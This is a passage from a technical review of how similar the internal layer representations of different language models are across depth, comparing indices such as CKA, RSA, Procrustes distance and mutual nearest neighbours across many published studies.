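Han and colleagues put CKA through a harder version of the test, again with image models. They treated one network as an unknown brain and checked whether, of six candidate networks, the one with the same architecture had the highest CKA score. It did for every target they tried, though some candidates with quite different architectures scored almost as high.

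Neither group tested Procrustes distance or mutual k-NN in this way, and Kornblith and colleagues did not include RSA. The layer-matching test is also easier than determining whether late layers diverge, because an index only has to rank the candidates for a given layer correctly. Showing that late layers diverge requires comparing scores from different depths, where the variances and the effective number of dimensions may differ considerably. Those differences alone can make an index's values rise or fall with depth, even if it gets every ranking right.

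## The view that late layers diverge most between models

The argument for late divergence is that all models receive the same text, but each one scores its own vocabulary, is trained on its own objective and tends to begin answers in its own way. Their representations should therefore start out similar and diverge in the layers closer to the output.

A different vocabulary would not by itself lower a similarity index. If two models arrange different output vectors in the same way, their late layers can still arrange the inputs in the same way, and any rotation-invariant index will then be high. The argument works only if late layers change which inputs lie close together.

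There is good reason to think that late layers diverge most between models. To give a token a high score, the final vector needs a large dot product with that token's vector in the output matrix, so texts with the same predicted next token tend to have similar final vectors, whatever they are about. Suppose one model opens every answer with "The answer is", while another answers directly. Given a sum and a question about a capital city, the first model predicts the same next token for both prompts, so their final vectors can be close together. The second has to keep the vectors apart because it must predict "4" for one prompt and "Paris" for the other. The distance between the prompts therefore differs between the models, which lowers RSA, CKA and possibly mutual k-NN.

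In their survey, Lu and colleagues describe a comparison between image networks trained with labels and image networks trained without them. The intermediate layers were strikingly similar, but the final layers diverged, with the label-trained networks emphasizing class structure. The survey also describes the opposite pattern, in which convolutional networks and vision transformers differed in their early layers under CKA and converged later. These two designs process an image very differently from the first step, even when they have the same task. It is natural to expect divergence in the late layers only if the networks differ mainly in what they have to produce.

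### The evidence from early language models

For language models, the view dates from the time of BERT. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compared ten models with 3 to 24 layers: three versions of ELMo, the original GPT, two sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of XLNet. These models had different training objectives. The GPT models predict the next word from the words before it, ELMo does this in both directions, BERT fills in masked words, and XLNet predicts words in varying orders.

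The inputs came from the development set of the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English sentences. Each row of an activation matrix stood for one word. When a tokenizer split a word, the researchers kept the vector of its last piece, so each row stood for the same word in every model. They computed linear CKA, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA between the layers of all the models.

The heatmaps for all three indices had bright stripes at the lower layers, most clearly under CKA. Wu and colleagues concluded that lower layers are more similar across architectures than higher ones, which they attributed to the lower layers being closer to the input, "which is always the same words." The heatmaps looked much the same on a second corpus of web text. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Voita and colleagues, which found a similar pattern in transformers with different objectives.

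In another comparison, Wu and colleagues found that the bottom layers of trained models resembled many layers of randomly initialized ones, which supports the explanation. They suggest that an untrained network may simply pass information from bottom to top, so the bottom layers of a trained model may also remain close to the input.

However, this is weaker evidence about late layers than it appears. A stripe is a row of the heatmap that stays bright across many columns. It means that a low layer in one model resembles many layers in another, including later ones, but it does not show that two late layers at the same depth are dissimilar. Wu and colleagues also judged the pattern by eye and did not quantify the drop.

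The most similar layers in two models can be at different relative depths. BERT-base and BERT-large matched best at the same relative depth, but XLNet's lower layers resembled BERT's higher layers, possibly because of XLNet's unusual objective. Comparing only the last thirds of XLNet and BERT would miss this similarity.

The study also compared individual neurons, or single columns of the activation matrix. The researchers found the most strongly correlated column in one layer for each column in the other, then averaged these correlations. The average was high between layers of the same model and low between models, even where the whole layers were fairly similar by CKA. Predicting each column from all the columns of another model's layer gave the highest cross-model similarities of any measure they tried. Much of what the models share is therefore spread over combinations of dimensions,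 as expected if their axes are largely arbitrary.

The best evidence that the objective matters comes from the transformer version of ELMo, which has the same objective as the other two versions but not their recurrent design. Its layers resembled those of the other ELMo models and were closer to GPT's than to BERT's or XLNet's. GPT, BERT and XLNet are all transformers, so transformer design cannot explain why GPT was closer.

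Models in one family may resemble each other partly because they usually learn from the same text, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. But some of the resemblance exists before training, since randomly initialized GPT-2 models were already more similar to each other than to randomly initialized XLNet models.

The 2020 result doesn't transfer directly to the models that researchers compare now. Most of these predict the next token from left to right, so the largest difference among the older models has nearly disappeared. The remaining differences are in vocabulary, training data and the later training that teaches a model how to answer.

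### The drop after correctness becomes readable

*Convergence Without Understanding* reports and quantifies a much larger drop. Usama and Chang compared 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and added Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B to check one of their other findings at a larger scale. The inputs were 800 problems, 200 each from test sets on school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They recorded the vector of the last input token at every layer and compared models with linear CKA.

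They did not divide the models at a fixed depth. Instead, they looked for the layer at which a model's activations first reveal whether it will get the problem right:

1. Run the model on the problems and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. At each layer, train a probe, a simple classifier that sees only that layer's vector, to predict the mark.
3. Find the first layer at which the probe's accuracy is above chance, and split the model there.

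Across the 91 pairs of models, CKA averaged 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it. The drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 pairs, so it cannot be due to a few unusual models. Usama and Chang interpret this to mean that the models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently.

The gap shrank from 0.60 to 0.52 when the prompts asked the models to reason step by step. The paper suggests that such prompts push the models toward more structured and less individual output. This fits the argument about how answers begin, because a model is preparing its first word at the last input token.

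But a layer after the split is not necessarily a late one. A probe can predict correctness better than chance without detecting anything like a decision. If a model is good at science and bad at mathematics, the probe only has to recognize the type of problem, and a fairly early layer may already separate the types. Gabriel and colleagues ran into this problem with Pythia, one of their five small models. Its activations seemed to predict which questions it would answer correctly, but it had got 0 of 24 arithmetic questions right and 21 of 24 factual ones. Within the factual questions, they could no longer detect the signal.

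The definition of chance could also move the split. For a related set of probes, Usama and Chang report baselines of 55 percent from shuffled labels and 62.9 percent from always guessing the more common outcome. A probe will usually exceed the lower baseline at an earlier layer.

The paper doesn't report where the splits fall, or how it pairs the layers of two models that split at different depths. In a 32-layer model, the "after" side would include the whole middle of the network if the split fell at layer 6, but only the last few layers if it fell at layer 28.

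The paper's other figures complicate a simple late-layer interpretation. In a separate comparison by depth, average CKA was 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in what the paper calls deep layers. If those deep layers roughly match the last third of each model, 0.917 is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.274 for the same region, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Randomly initialized models also scored higher than trained ones, which makes the absolute values harder to interpret.

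The same comparison gives a CKA of 0.000 for the token embeddings, which seems to contradict the claim that models start out alike. Usama and Chang attribute the zero to different tokenizer vocabularies. A more likely cause is that the comparison uses the last token of each prompt. If every prompt ends with the same token, its embedding is identical in all 800 rows, and subtracting the column means leaves only zeros.

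Usama and Chang computed CKA between models separately for problems that most models failed and problems that most models solved. The two scores were about equal in the early layers. At layer 18, with every model's depth rescaled to 20 layers, CKA was 0.189 lower on the problems that most models solved. This supports the more limited claim that models diverge late on some kinds of input.

### Cross-family profiles by depth

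Most studies that report similarity at stated depths do not find that it declines steadily with depth. Wolfram and Schein found that corresponding layers of different models give similar nearest neighbors, including a pair near the output. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, challenge the view more directly because they measured how a layer affects the output as well as what it contains.

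The comparison covered 23 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3). Each row of the activation matrix represented one of 1,456 words and was the average last-token vector over several text snippets ending in that word. Although late layers are said to diverge most between models, debiased CKA was high at 87 percent of the way through the network, averaging 0.76 over the 207 cross-family pairs, or 0.88 with extreme values clipped.

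To measure a layer's effect on the output, they computed for each word $t$ the vector

$$v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the word's vector in the output matrix, adjusted for the final normalization. The matrix $J_\ell$ contains average derivatives, which describe how the final layer's vectors respond to small changes at layer $\ell$. The result, $v_t$, is the direction in which a small push at layer $\ell$ most increases the model's tendency to produce the word. Debiased CKA between different model families' arrangements of these directions rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87 percent depth. It should have fallen with depth if late layers served each model's output in a way specific to that model.

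The output vectors, without any layers in between, scored 0.64. Different families therefore arrange the words they share in fairly similar ways, which weakens the argument from vocabulary. However, the curve still has to fall from 0.78 to 0.64 somewhere in the last eighth of the network, because at the final layer $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $v_t$ equals $u_t$. These scores compare directions of influence, and activations may behave differently. In Murphy and Brostow's comparison of video classifiers, similarity between families rose with depth for the directions but fell for the activations.

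Their setup also favors agreement between language models. Every word had to be a single token in all five tokenizers, which excludes the parts of the vocabularies that differ most. Base models have not learned a particular style of answering, and averaging over snippets removes much of what is specific to any one context. Late layers might still diverge on ordinary prompts given to instruction-tuned models.

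Gabriel and colleagues examined the final layer, where agreement between their five small models recovers. In three of the four transformers (Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo), the texts' nearest neighbors changed sharply at the transition into the last layer. These changes were positively correlated across the three models, so preparing the output seems to have moved them in a shared direction. Qwen and Mamba, which is not a transformer, did not show this pattern.

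They also rotated all five models into a common space and tested whether they could identify a text in one model from its position in another. On texts left out of the fitting, this worked 91 percent of the time at the final layer and 26 to 40 percent of the time in the middle of the network, compared with 3 percent by chance. The lower accuracy in the middle may be partly due to a few very large directions, since two principal components accounted for at least 98 percent of the variance in the transformers' middle layers. Even so, these models clearly did not differ most at their final layers.

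*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) partly supports this view. It finds that the middle layers whose representations have the most independent directions of variation can predict each other across networks but do not predict the later layers. This leaves open whether the later layers of two networks would predict each other.

*Semantic Convergence* (2025) compares features that sparse autoencoders extract from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Under SVCCA and RSA, the middle layers were more similar than the early and late layers. Under another measure, however, some early and late layer pairs had the highest correlations. Both models belong to one family, so the results provide little evidence about divergence between models from different developers.

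A comparison in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) comes closer to testing the argument. Qwen3-8B, which generates text, and NV-Embed-v2, which produces text embeddings, shared about half of their nearest neighbors across many pairs of early and middle layers, where the view predicts that models with different objectives will agree. Language models and image models, which do not receive the same input, aligned mainly in later layers. This alignment was weak, with a peak mutual k-NN score of 0.143, but its position suggests that early similarity depends on shared input and that later layers can converge without it.

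### What the view predicts

The strong form of this view predicts that similarity between model families falls through the last third of the network. The profiles from Murphy and Brostow and from Gabriel and colleagues count against this, at least for base models. A weaker form places the drop in the last few layers, just before the model computes vocabulary scores. Studies that stop at 87 percent depth or sample only every quarter of the network could easily miss such a drop.

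Either form of this view should hold when the index changes. RSA can show a decline where Procrustes shows a rise on the same activations, as Wu and Khosla found through the middle layers, so a falling curve from one index is not enough to support it.

If the proposed causes are correct, two models trained with the same data, objective and vocabulary but different random seeds should diverge much less in their late layers than two models from different families. If they diverge just as much, differences between developers do not explain the divergence. Giving two families the same tokenizer should reduce the late drop in similarity, and instruction tuning by different developers should increase it.

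Late layers should also be more similar on texts where two models predict the same next token. In a related comparison, Usama and Chang found the reverse, with a CKA of 0.906 on problems where two models gave the same answer and 0.951 where their answers differed. However, they averaged over middle layers, so their result does not test the prediction for late layers.

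## The view that models correspond at every depth

The opposing view is that separately trained models arrange texts in much the same way at corresponding depths, from the first layer to the last. Its main proponents, Wolfram and Schein, split it into two claims: layers at different depths of one model give a text different nearest neighbors, and layers at corresponding depths of different models give it similar ones. On this view, a model with more layers goes through the same sequence of arrangements in more steps.

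The argument depends on two claims, that a text's neighbors change with depth and that they change similarly in different models. If a text had the same neighbors at every layer, agreement between two models might mean only that some texts are obviously alike. If the neighbors changed differently in each model, the changes could be accidents of training. Agreement that appears mainly at corresponding depths is harder to explain in either way.

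### The evidence from 24 models

The 24 open-weight models have 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. They come from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and all are transformers except Falcon Mamba. Wolfram and Schein used the same 2,048 web texts and last-token vectors as before to compute mutual k-NN ($k=10$, cosine distance) for every pair of layers in every pair of models. This produced 276 heatmaps, one for each pair of models.

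The ice-climbing page illustrates both claims. Llama and Gemma shared most of its neighbors at each matched pair of layers (Llama's 10 with Gemma's 20, and Llama's 30 with Gemma's 40), while Llama's layers 10 and 30 had none in common. The layers in the later pair are at almost the same relative depth, 0.94 and 0.95, but those in the earlier pair are at 0.31 and 0.48.

The Twitter endings may explain the agreement at the earlier pair. Wolfram and Schein found no such surface feature at the later pair, though they say there may be one. They think a shared cue would not explain away the result, because two separately trained models would still have to use the same cue at corresponding depths and stop using it in later layers.

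The heatmaps generally have a bright diagonal. In the comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma-2-9B, the diagonal remains when $k$ is 1, so it does not depend on counting ten neighbors.

### How the diagonal was tested

Neighboring cells of a heatmap are not independent, since each layer only adds an update to the residual stream. Wolfram and Schein therefore used a block bootstrap, which compares the real heatmap with scrambled versions that keep this local similarity:

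1. Mark the cells near the diagonal. In a heatmap with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, where $n\ge m$, these are the cells in row $i$ and column $j$ for which $j\le i\le j+n-m$.
2. Subtract the average score of all other cells from the average score of the marked ones.
3. Build a scrambled heatmap from randomly drawn blocks of 5 by 5 cells, and compute the same difference.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of scrambled heatmaps whose difference is at least as large as the real one.

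The largest p-value for any pair of models was 0.00484, or 0.0154 with blocks of 10 by 10, so the result was significant at the 0.05 level for every pair. A simple t-test greatly overstated the evidence because it treats the cells as independent. Its largest p-value was $8\times10^{-7}$.

The test is much easier to pass when two models differ greatly in depth, because the marked band widens as the difference grows. The band covers 26 percent of the heatmap for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 81 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16. A significant result for such a pair shows little more than that the first layers of one model differ from the last layers of the other.

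The models are also not all independent. In 60 of the 276 pairs, both models come from the same developer, and a few pairs consist of a base model and its own instruction-tuned version. But all 216 pairs with models from different developers passed.

The bootstrap averages over the whole diagonal, so a pair of models could pass even if their late layers matched poorly. The evidence about late layers comes from a separate plot, in which Wolfram and Schein show the score of each layer's best match in the other model against depth. The scores varied little, and the best matches stayed close to proportional depth. This flatness is the part of their result that most directly contradicts late divergence, but they give no statistical test for it.

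Gabriel and colleagues found partial support for the view that models correspond at every depth. At the final layer of their five small models, the nearest-neighbor match averaged 0.324 on one set of inputs and 0.407 on another, about 50 and 65 times the chance level. But the distance correlations dipped in the middle of the network, so the models correspond in late layers but not equally well at every depth.

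### Why the 2020 study found something else

Wolfram and Schein contrast their result with that of Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Wolfram and Schein measured the best match for each layer, and the bright stripes in the 2020 heatmaps do not rule out a good match for every late layer.

The indices differ too, since neighbor overlap reflects local structure (the closest texts) and CKA reflects global structure (all pairs). Wu and Khosla show with simulated data that local and global measures can give very different results. They placed 20 points in five classes and moved the classes without changing the arrangement of points within each. A correlation restricted to close neighbors stayed at 1.00, while ordinary RSA was 0.14. When they kept the classes in place and shuffled the points within each, the local correlation was −0.16 and RSA was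 0.93. Late layers could therefore have similar neighbors but low CKA.

Wu and Khosla tested for such a gap in 16 real models, using a version of RSA that gives weight only to pairs of nearby sentences. At the penultimate layer, on 10,000 web sentences, agreement was about 0.10 when they counted each sentence's 50 nearest neighbors, 0.31 with 2,000 neighbors, and 0.53 with all pairs. Agreement therefore depended on scale, but this explanation requires late layers to agree more locally than globally, and they agreed less.

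Their local score is stricter than mutual k-NN, however. It depends on whether two models rank nearby pairs in the same order, whereas mutual k-NN depends only on which texts are nearby. Two models can share all ten neighbors but rank them in opposite orders. Wu and Khosla also made this comparison at only one depth. A proper test would require following CKA and neighbor overlap through the layers of the same models, which neither they nor Wolfram and Schein did.

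The age of the models may matter as much as the index, since the 2020 models differed much more in their training objectives. Murphy and Brostow found high CKA near the output of recent base models, which suggests that a global index need not fall there. This evidence is indirect, because they also used different inputs. Wu and Khosla's 16 models would allow a direct test, since eight are BERT-style encoders and eight predict text from left to right, but their depth curves average over all pairs and do not separate the two groups.

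The choice of inputs is the best tested of these explanations, but only part of it has been tested. Wolfram and Schein found the diagonal again on film reviews but not on random strings of characters, and instruction tuning changed Gemma-2-9B's late layers on instruction prompts but not on web text. So the choice of text can change the result even when the index stays the same. But Wolfram and Schein always used the last token, whereas the 2020 study used a vector for every word in a sentence, and neither study tested whether that difference matters.

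### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a much broader claim about agreement between models. They propose that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, text and images are the shadows, and the models are supposed to recover the reality behind them.

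Proponents of this view expect models' representations to converge for three reasons. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions.

They also prove a result for an idealized case. Suppose a model learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations drawn at random. Under suitable conditions, the dot product of two of its vectors becomes

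$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}+c$$

The fraction measures how much more likely $x_a$ becomes once $x_b$ has occurred nearby, and $c$ is a constant. If images and captions record the same events without loss, they have the same co-occurrence probabilities, so models trained on either have the same dot products up to a constant. Real captions leave out a great deal, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof does not strictly cover them.

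In their main experiments with language models, Huh and colleagues compared them with vision models rather than with one another, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. They gave the captions to the language model and the images to the vision model. They then averaged the language model's token vectors at each layer, computed mutual k-NN with $k=10$ for every pair of layers, and kept the highest score. Models that were better at predicting text aligned better with vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They leave open whether 0.16 means strong alignment plus noise or a large remaining difference.

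Their choice of index and token affected the result. The last token alone gave no strong signal, and CKA showed only a very weak trend. When they restricted CKA to pairs of close neighbors, the trend became clearer as the neighborhoods shrank.

Later work has narrowed the claim. The trend holds for newer language models if the captions are clean and informative, according to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, but alignment between language and vision models remains far below alignment within either kind. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that the trend weakens as the collection grows beyond 1,024 items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the low overlap on large collections to the fixed number of neighbors, since the ten nearest of a million items lie much closer than the ten nearest of a thousand. It also reports that correcting for chance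 largely removes the growth in CKA with model size but not the growth in neighbor overlap. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that some global structure still converges after such a correction.

None of this establishes what happens in late layers. Keeping only the best pair of layers hides where in the network the models agree, and the proof concerns the vectors the training objective acts on, not the layers before them. The hypothesis could be true even if most layers had no counterpart in other models. Wolfram and Schein's models could also correspond at every depth for reasons that have little to do with reality, such as a shared sensitivity to how web pages end.

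### Layer correspondence across model sizes

If models share a sequence of arrangements, a small model has to fit it into fewer layers. The middle of the network is compressed most. Wolfram and Schein suggest that the first 15 to 20 layers generally correspond one to one because any model has to parse its input, whereas the middle layers may do more abstract work that a small model can do in fewer layers.

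Most methods match each layer separately, so several layers of one model can share the same best match in the other model, while some of the other model's layers go unmatched. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, match all the layers at once. For each pair of layers, their method computes a cost from how well the individual columns can be paired by correlation. It then distributes each layer of one model across the layers of the other at the lowest total cost, with every layer receiving an equal share. The method does not require early layers to match early layers.

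They applied it to two sizes each of Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, averaging the vectors over the tokens in each of 2,552 short prompts. The matches followed the diagonal, and a single layer of a shallower model often matched several consecutive layers of a deeper one. The diagonal did not appear when they matched each layer separately, whether they used the same column costs, linear prediction or RSA.

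This is good evidence that the order of layers carries over between sizes, but weaker evidence that the late layers are similar. Because every layer must receive an equal share, the method matches each late layer to something in the other model, even if nothing there resembles it. The scores also depend only slightly on finding the right layers. When Shah and Khosla used the matches to predict one model's activations from the other's, the correlation on held-out data was 0.558 for the two Llama models and 0.510 for the two Qwen models. With the layer matches shuffled, it was still 0.510 for Llama and 0.494 for Qwen.

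*Semantic Convergence* shows similarity measures disagreeing about one late layer, layer 39 of Gemma-2-9B. Its SVCCA score averaged only 0.374, while the highest score, for a pair of middle layers, was 0.73. Yet its pairing with layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B was among the best matches by average correlation between matched features. The pairings of the two models' second layers and of their sixth layers were also among the best by that measure, which is consistent with the one-to-one match that Wolfram and Schein describe for early layers.

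Some researchers already rely on this kind of correspondence. Gu, Chen and colleagues (*Beyond Neural Incompatibility*, 2025) transfer knowledge from larger to smaller Llama 2 models. They select as many important layers from the large model as the small one has, pair the layers in order, and train the small model's layers one after another to imitate the layers they are paired with. The small models improved on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. This shows that pairing layers in order is useful, but training can create a correspondence that did not already exist.

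One result suggests that particular information can move to a very different depth as models grow. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. In Qwen 2.5, the probes worked best at relative depths of 0.96 and 0.97 in the 1.5 and 3 billion parameter models, but at 0.02 and 0.03 in the 14 and 32 billion parameter models. Stretching a shared sequence over more layers would not produce this shift from the end of the network to the beginning.

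The conflict may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. If a probe works almost equally well at many layers, a tiny difference in performance can move its best layer from one end of the network to the other. A probe also needs only one direction that separates the two kinds of prompt, and that direction may have little effect on which texts are nearest neighbors.

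## The view that the scores depend too much on the choice of index

Each of the two opposing views relies mainly on one index. Usama and Chang found their drop in late layers with CKA, and Wolfram and Schein found their diagonal with neighbor overlap. A skeptic doesn't have to take either side, because changing only the index can change the ranking for the same activations. If this happens even among indices with the same invariances, a curve from one index is weak evidence about late layers.

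### Four indices on the same final layers

The main early case for this view comes from Klabunde and colleagues. They compared the final layers of 11 base models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama, Falcon, GPT-J, OPT and StableLM Alpha, using the last token of each prompt. The prompts came from Winogrande, a commonsense test in which a model chooses between two options to fill a blank, and HumanEval, where each prompt describes code to write. For the HumanEval prompts, they added CodeLlama and its Python version.

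They scored every pair of models with four indices, all of which ignore rotation and uniform scaling:

- Procrustes distance
- aligned cosine similarity, which applies the best rotation and then averages the cosine between each text's two vectors
- the norm of the difference between the two layers' tables of pairwise similarities
- k-NN Jaccard similarity, which compares lists of nearest neighbors

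Each index gives a heatmap of scores for pairs of models, and the rank correlation between two heatmaps measures how closely the indices agree on the order of the pairs. This correlation averaged only 0.35 on Winogrande and 0.65 on HumanEval. On Winogrande, Falcon looked unlike the other models under Procrustes and Jaccard. Under the other two indices, Falcon stood out less, and GPT-J and OPT looked more dissimilar.

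An index's invariances determine which changes it ignores, but not how it weighs the other changes. Suppose that after the best rotation, one text's two vectors have length 10 and match almost perfectly, while another text's have length 1 and are nearly at right angles. The average cosine is about 0.5, which suggests a poor match. The squared Procrustes distance after scaling is only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2, because the short vectors barely affect it. Klabunde and colleagues suspect another kind of uneven weighting, in which a few dimensions with very large values make cosine-based indices less sensitive to differences in the other dimensions.

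Changing the prompts mattered about as much as changing the index. The average rank correlation between the Winogrande and HumanEval heatmaps was 0.34. Under Procrustes, GPT-J was unremarkable on Winogrande but stood out as dissimilar on HumanEval. Klabunde and colleagues expected some difference, since the models had seen different amounts of code in training. But the disagreements between indices changed too. Procrustes and the norm of the difference gave different patterns on Winogrande and very similar ones on HumanEval, so a researcher can't assume that indices that agree on one set of prompts will agree on another.

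Rank correlations can exaggerate the differences between indices. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and if most pairs have nearly the same score, tiny differences decide their order. Klabunde and colleagues also looked only at the final layer, where they showed that the choice of index affects which models appear most alike. They did not test whether it affects which depths appear most alike across models, which is the question in dispute for late layers.

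### Why a score without an upper bound is hard to read

Klabunde and colleagues also point out that some indices have no clear upper bound. If every pair of models has about the same Procrustes distance, the models could all be similar or all be dissimilar, and it's impossible to tell which from the distances alone.

A score can also depend on how many texts the researcher used. The norm of the difference between two similarity tables is the square root of a sum over all pairs of texts, so doubling the number of texts about doubles the norm, even if the typical disagreement per pair stays the same. Unscaled Procrustes distance grows with the square root of the number of texts. Scaling both matrices limits the squared distance to 2, but that helps only if unrelated layers score close to 2. They may score lower when there are few texts and many dimensions, because a rotation can partly fit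 even unrelated points.

Readers need to know what score to expect from layers with nothing interesting in common. For mutual k-NN, Wolfram and Schein calculate that randomly chosen neighbors would almost never give a score above about 0.02. But this baseline is very weak, since two layers that both respond to the length of a text would exceed it.

The result also depends on the index when the baseline is an untrained network, which seems more demanding. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and the encoder of FLAN-T5-base, then repeated the comparison with random weights.

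| Weights | Mutual k-NN | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.18–0.30 | 0.013–0.015 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Random | 0.05–0.06 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.95 |

Training made the models far less similar according to CKA and Procrustes, but more similar according to mutual k-NN. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the trained models' low scores to a few very large dimensions. The untrained models' high scores may arise because random networks tend to place a small set of inputs at nearly equal distances from one another. Any two such arrangements can be rotated almost onto each other, even though their nearest neighbors are a matter of chance. The study used only 24 pairs of related or synonymous concepts as inputs, and this comparison covers only one pair of models. Still, a CKA of 0.8 can't serve as evidence of shared learning without a baseline.

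### Several indices on newer models

Wu and Khosla provide the evidence about depth that the 2023 comparison lacks. Besides RSA and Procrustes, they used linear predictivity, which fits a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's and correlates the mapped vectors with the actual ones. On their broad sample of sentences, linear predictivity and Procrustes both rose through the middle layers, while RSA declined overall.

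This split likely arises because Procrustes and linear predictivity both compare the texts' positions after fitting a map, whereas RSA compares the distances between texts. Invariance doesn't explain it, because the first two agreed even though Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections and linear predictivity allows any linear map.

Even with a single index, the trend depended on the texts. Under Procrustes, agreement between models started high and declined with depth for groups of sentences with the same meaning, but rose through the middle layers for groups with the same grammatical form and different content. A claim that models converge or diverge with depth therefore has to specify the texts as well as the index.

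Some of Wu and Khosla's findings didn't depend on the index. At every depth and under all three indices, models agreed least on the sentences that shared a grammatical form. They also gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered versions. Reversing a negation lowered agreement much more than swapping who did what to whom, at every depth and under every index. At the penultimate layer, reversing the negation reduced RSA from 0.43 to 0.18.

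The findings that held across indices came from comparing different texts at the same depth. Claims about late layers involve comparing different depths, as did the findings that depended on the index.

Cárdenas Piepereit's results show a similar problem in comparisons between model types. Middle-layer CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 among three models that read from left to right, and at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. The mutual k-NN ranges for the same two sets of comparisons largely overlapped, at 0.19 to 0.43 and 0.10 to 0.40.

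Indices do sometimes agree. *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 image models on 23 datasets. The similarities of model pairs, averaged over datasets, correlated highly across linear CKA, RBF CKA and RSA. The dataset mattered more, since some pairs were similar on one set of images and much less similar on another. These results are good evidence that the choice of index need not dominate the scores, but all three indices compare relations between inputs, and averaging over datasets smooths out disagreements on any one of them. The comparison did not include Procrustes or mutual k-NN.

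### Superposition

Indices could also agree and still miss what two models share. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a date. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which works if only a few features are active at once. Two models could have the same features but overlap them differently, so their raw activations would look less alike than their features are.

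In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate how mixing features within neurons affects indices that match individual neurons, or single columns of the activation matrix. If a neuron in one model responds to one feature and its best match in the other model mixes $n$ features equally, the two correlate at $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.58 for three features. If a neuron in one model combines features 1 and 2 and its match combines features 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.5.

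To test the idea, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks from different random seeds to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks did pack their shared features differently. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and compared the recovered features. This raised the matching score sharply for networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, which had few features in common to begin with.

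They also tried this on two image architectures, comparing copies trained from different seeds. Using the recovered features raised the score in both at a deep layer. At an intermediate layer, it raised the score less in one and lowered it in the other. If the late layers of language models pack features more tightly too, superposition could make the score decline with depth even when the features stay the same. But these experiments haven't shown this for language models. A neuron-matching score also isn't invariant to rotation, so in a residual stream it could be low just because the axes are arbitrary.

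Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, extend the argument to linear CKA and to a version of RSA that correlates dot products. Let the columns of $A$ be the directions that one model assigns to its features, and let $B$ hold the other model's directions for the same features. If the features are uncorrelated and equal in variance, then with many inputs

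$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_AG_B)}{\|G_A\|_F\,\|G_B\|_F},\qquad G_A=A^\top A,\quad G_B=B^\top B$$

The entries of $G_A$ and $G_B$ are dot products between feature directions. If the two packings differ only by a rotation, these dot products are the same and CKA is 1. Superposition lowers the score only when different features overlap in the two models.

Two models could represent the same three features differently in two dimensions. Suppose each feature is rarely active, positive when active, and never active at the same time as another. One model puts feature 3 in the opposite direction to feature 1, and the other puts it opposite feature 2. All three features are distinguishable in both models, but the CKA between the models is 3/5.

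If two models represent the same $n$ features along independent random directions in $m$ dimensions, the numerator averages $m^2n$ and the denominator about $mn(m+n)$, in the same units. The score is therefore about $m/(m+n)$. With 4,096 dimensions and ten times as many features, the two models would score about 0.09. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that two models with identical features can score lower than two that share only some features but compress them less.

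Real language models are not this extreme. If every model packed many equally important features at random, Murphy and Brostow could not have found an average CKA of 0.76 near the output. Either the packings are related, or a few features account for most of the variance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their random case does not cover networks with similar inductive biases.

Their test on trained models is also less conclusive than the mathematics. In image models, one model's recovered features usually predicted another model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But they trained the autoencoders jointly, so each model's features also had to reconstruct the other model's activations. Some of the improvement would therefore be expected even if superposition had hidden nothing.

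### Why indices may be right to disagree

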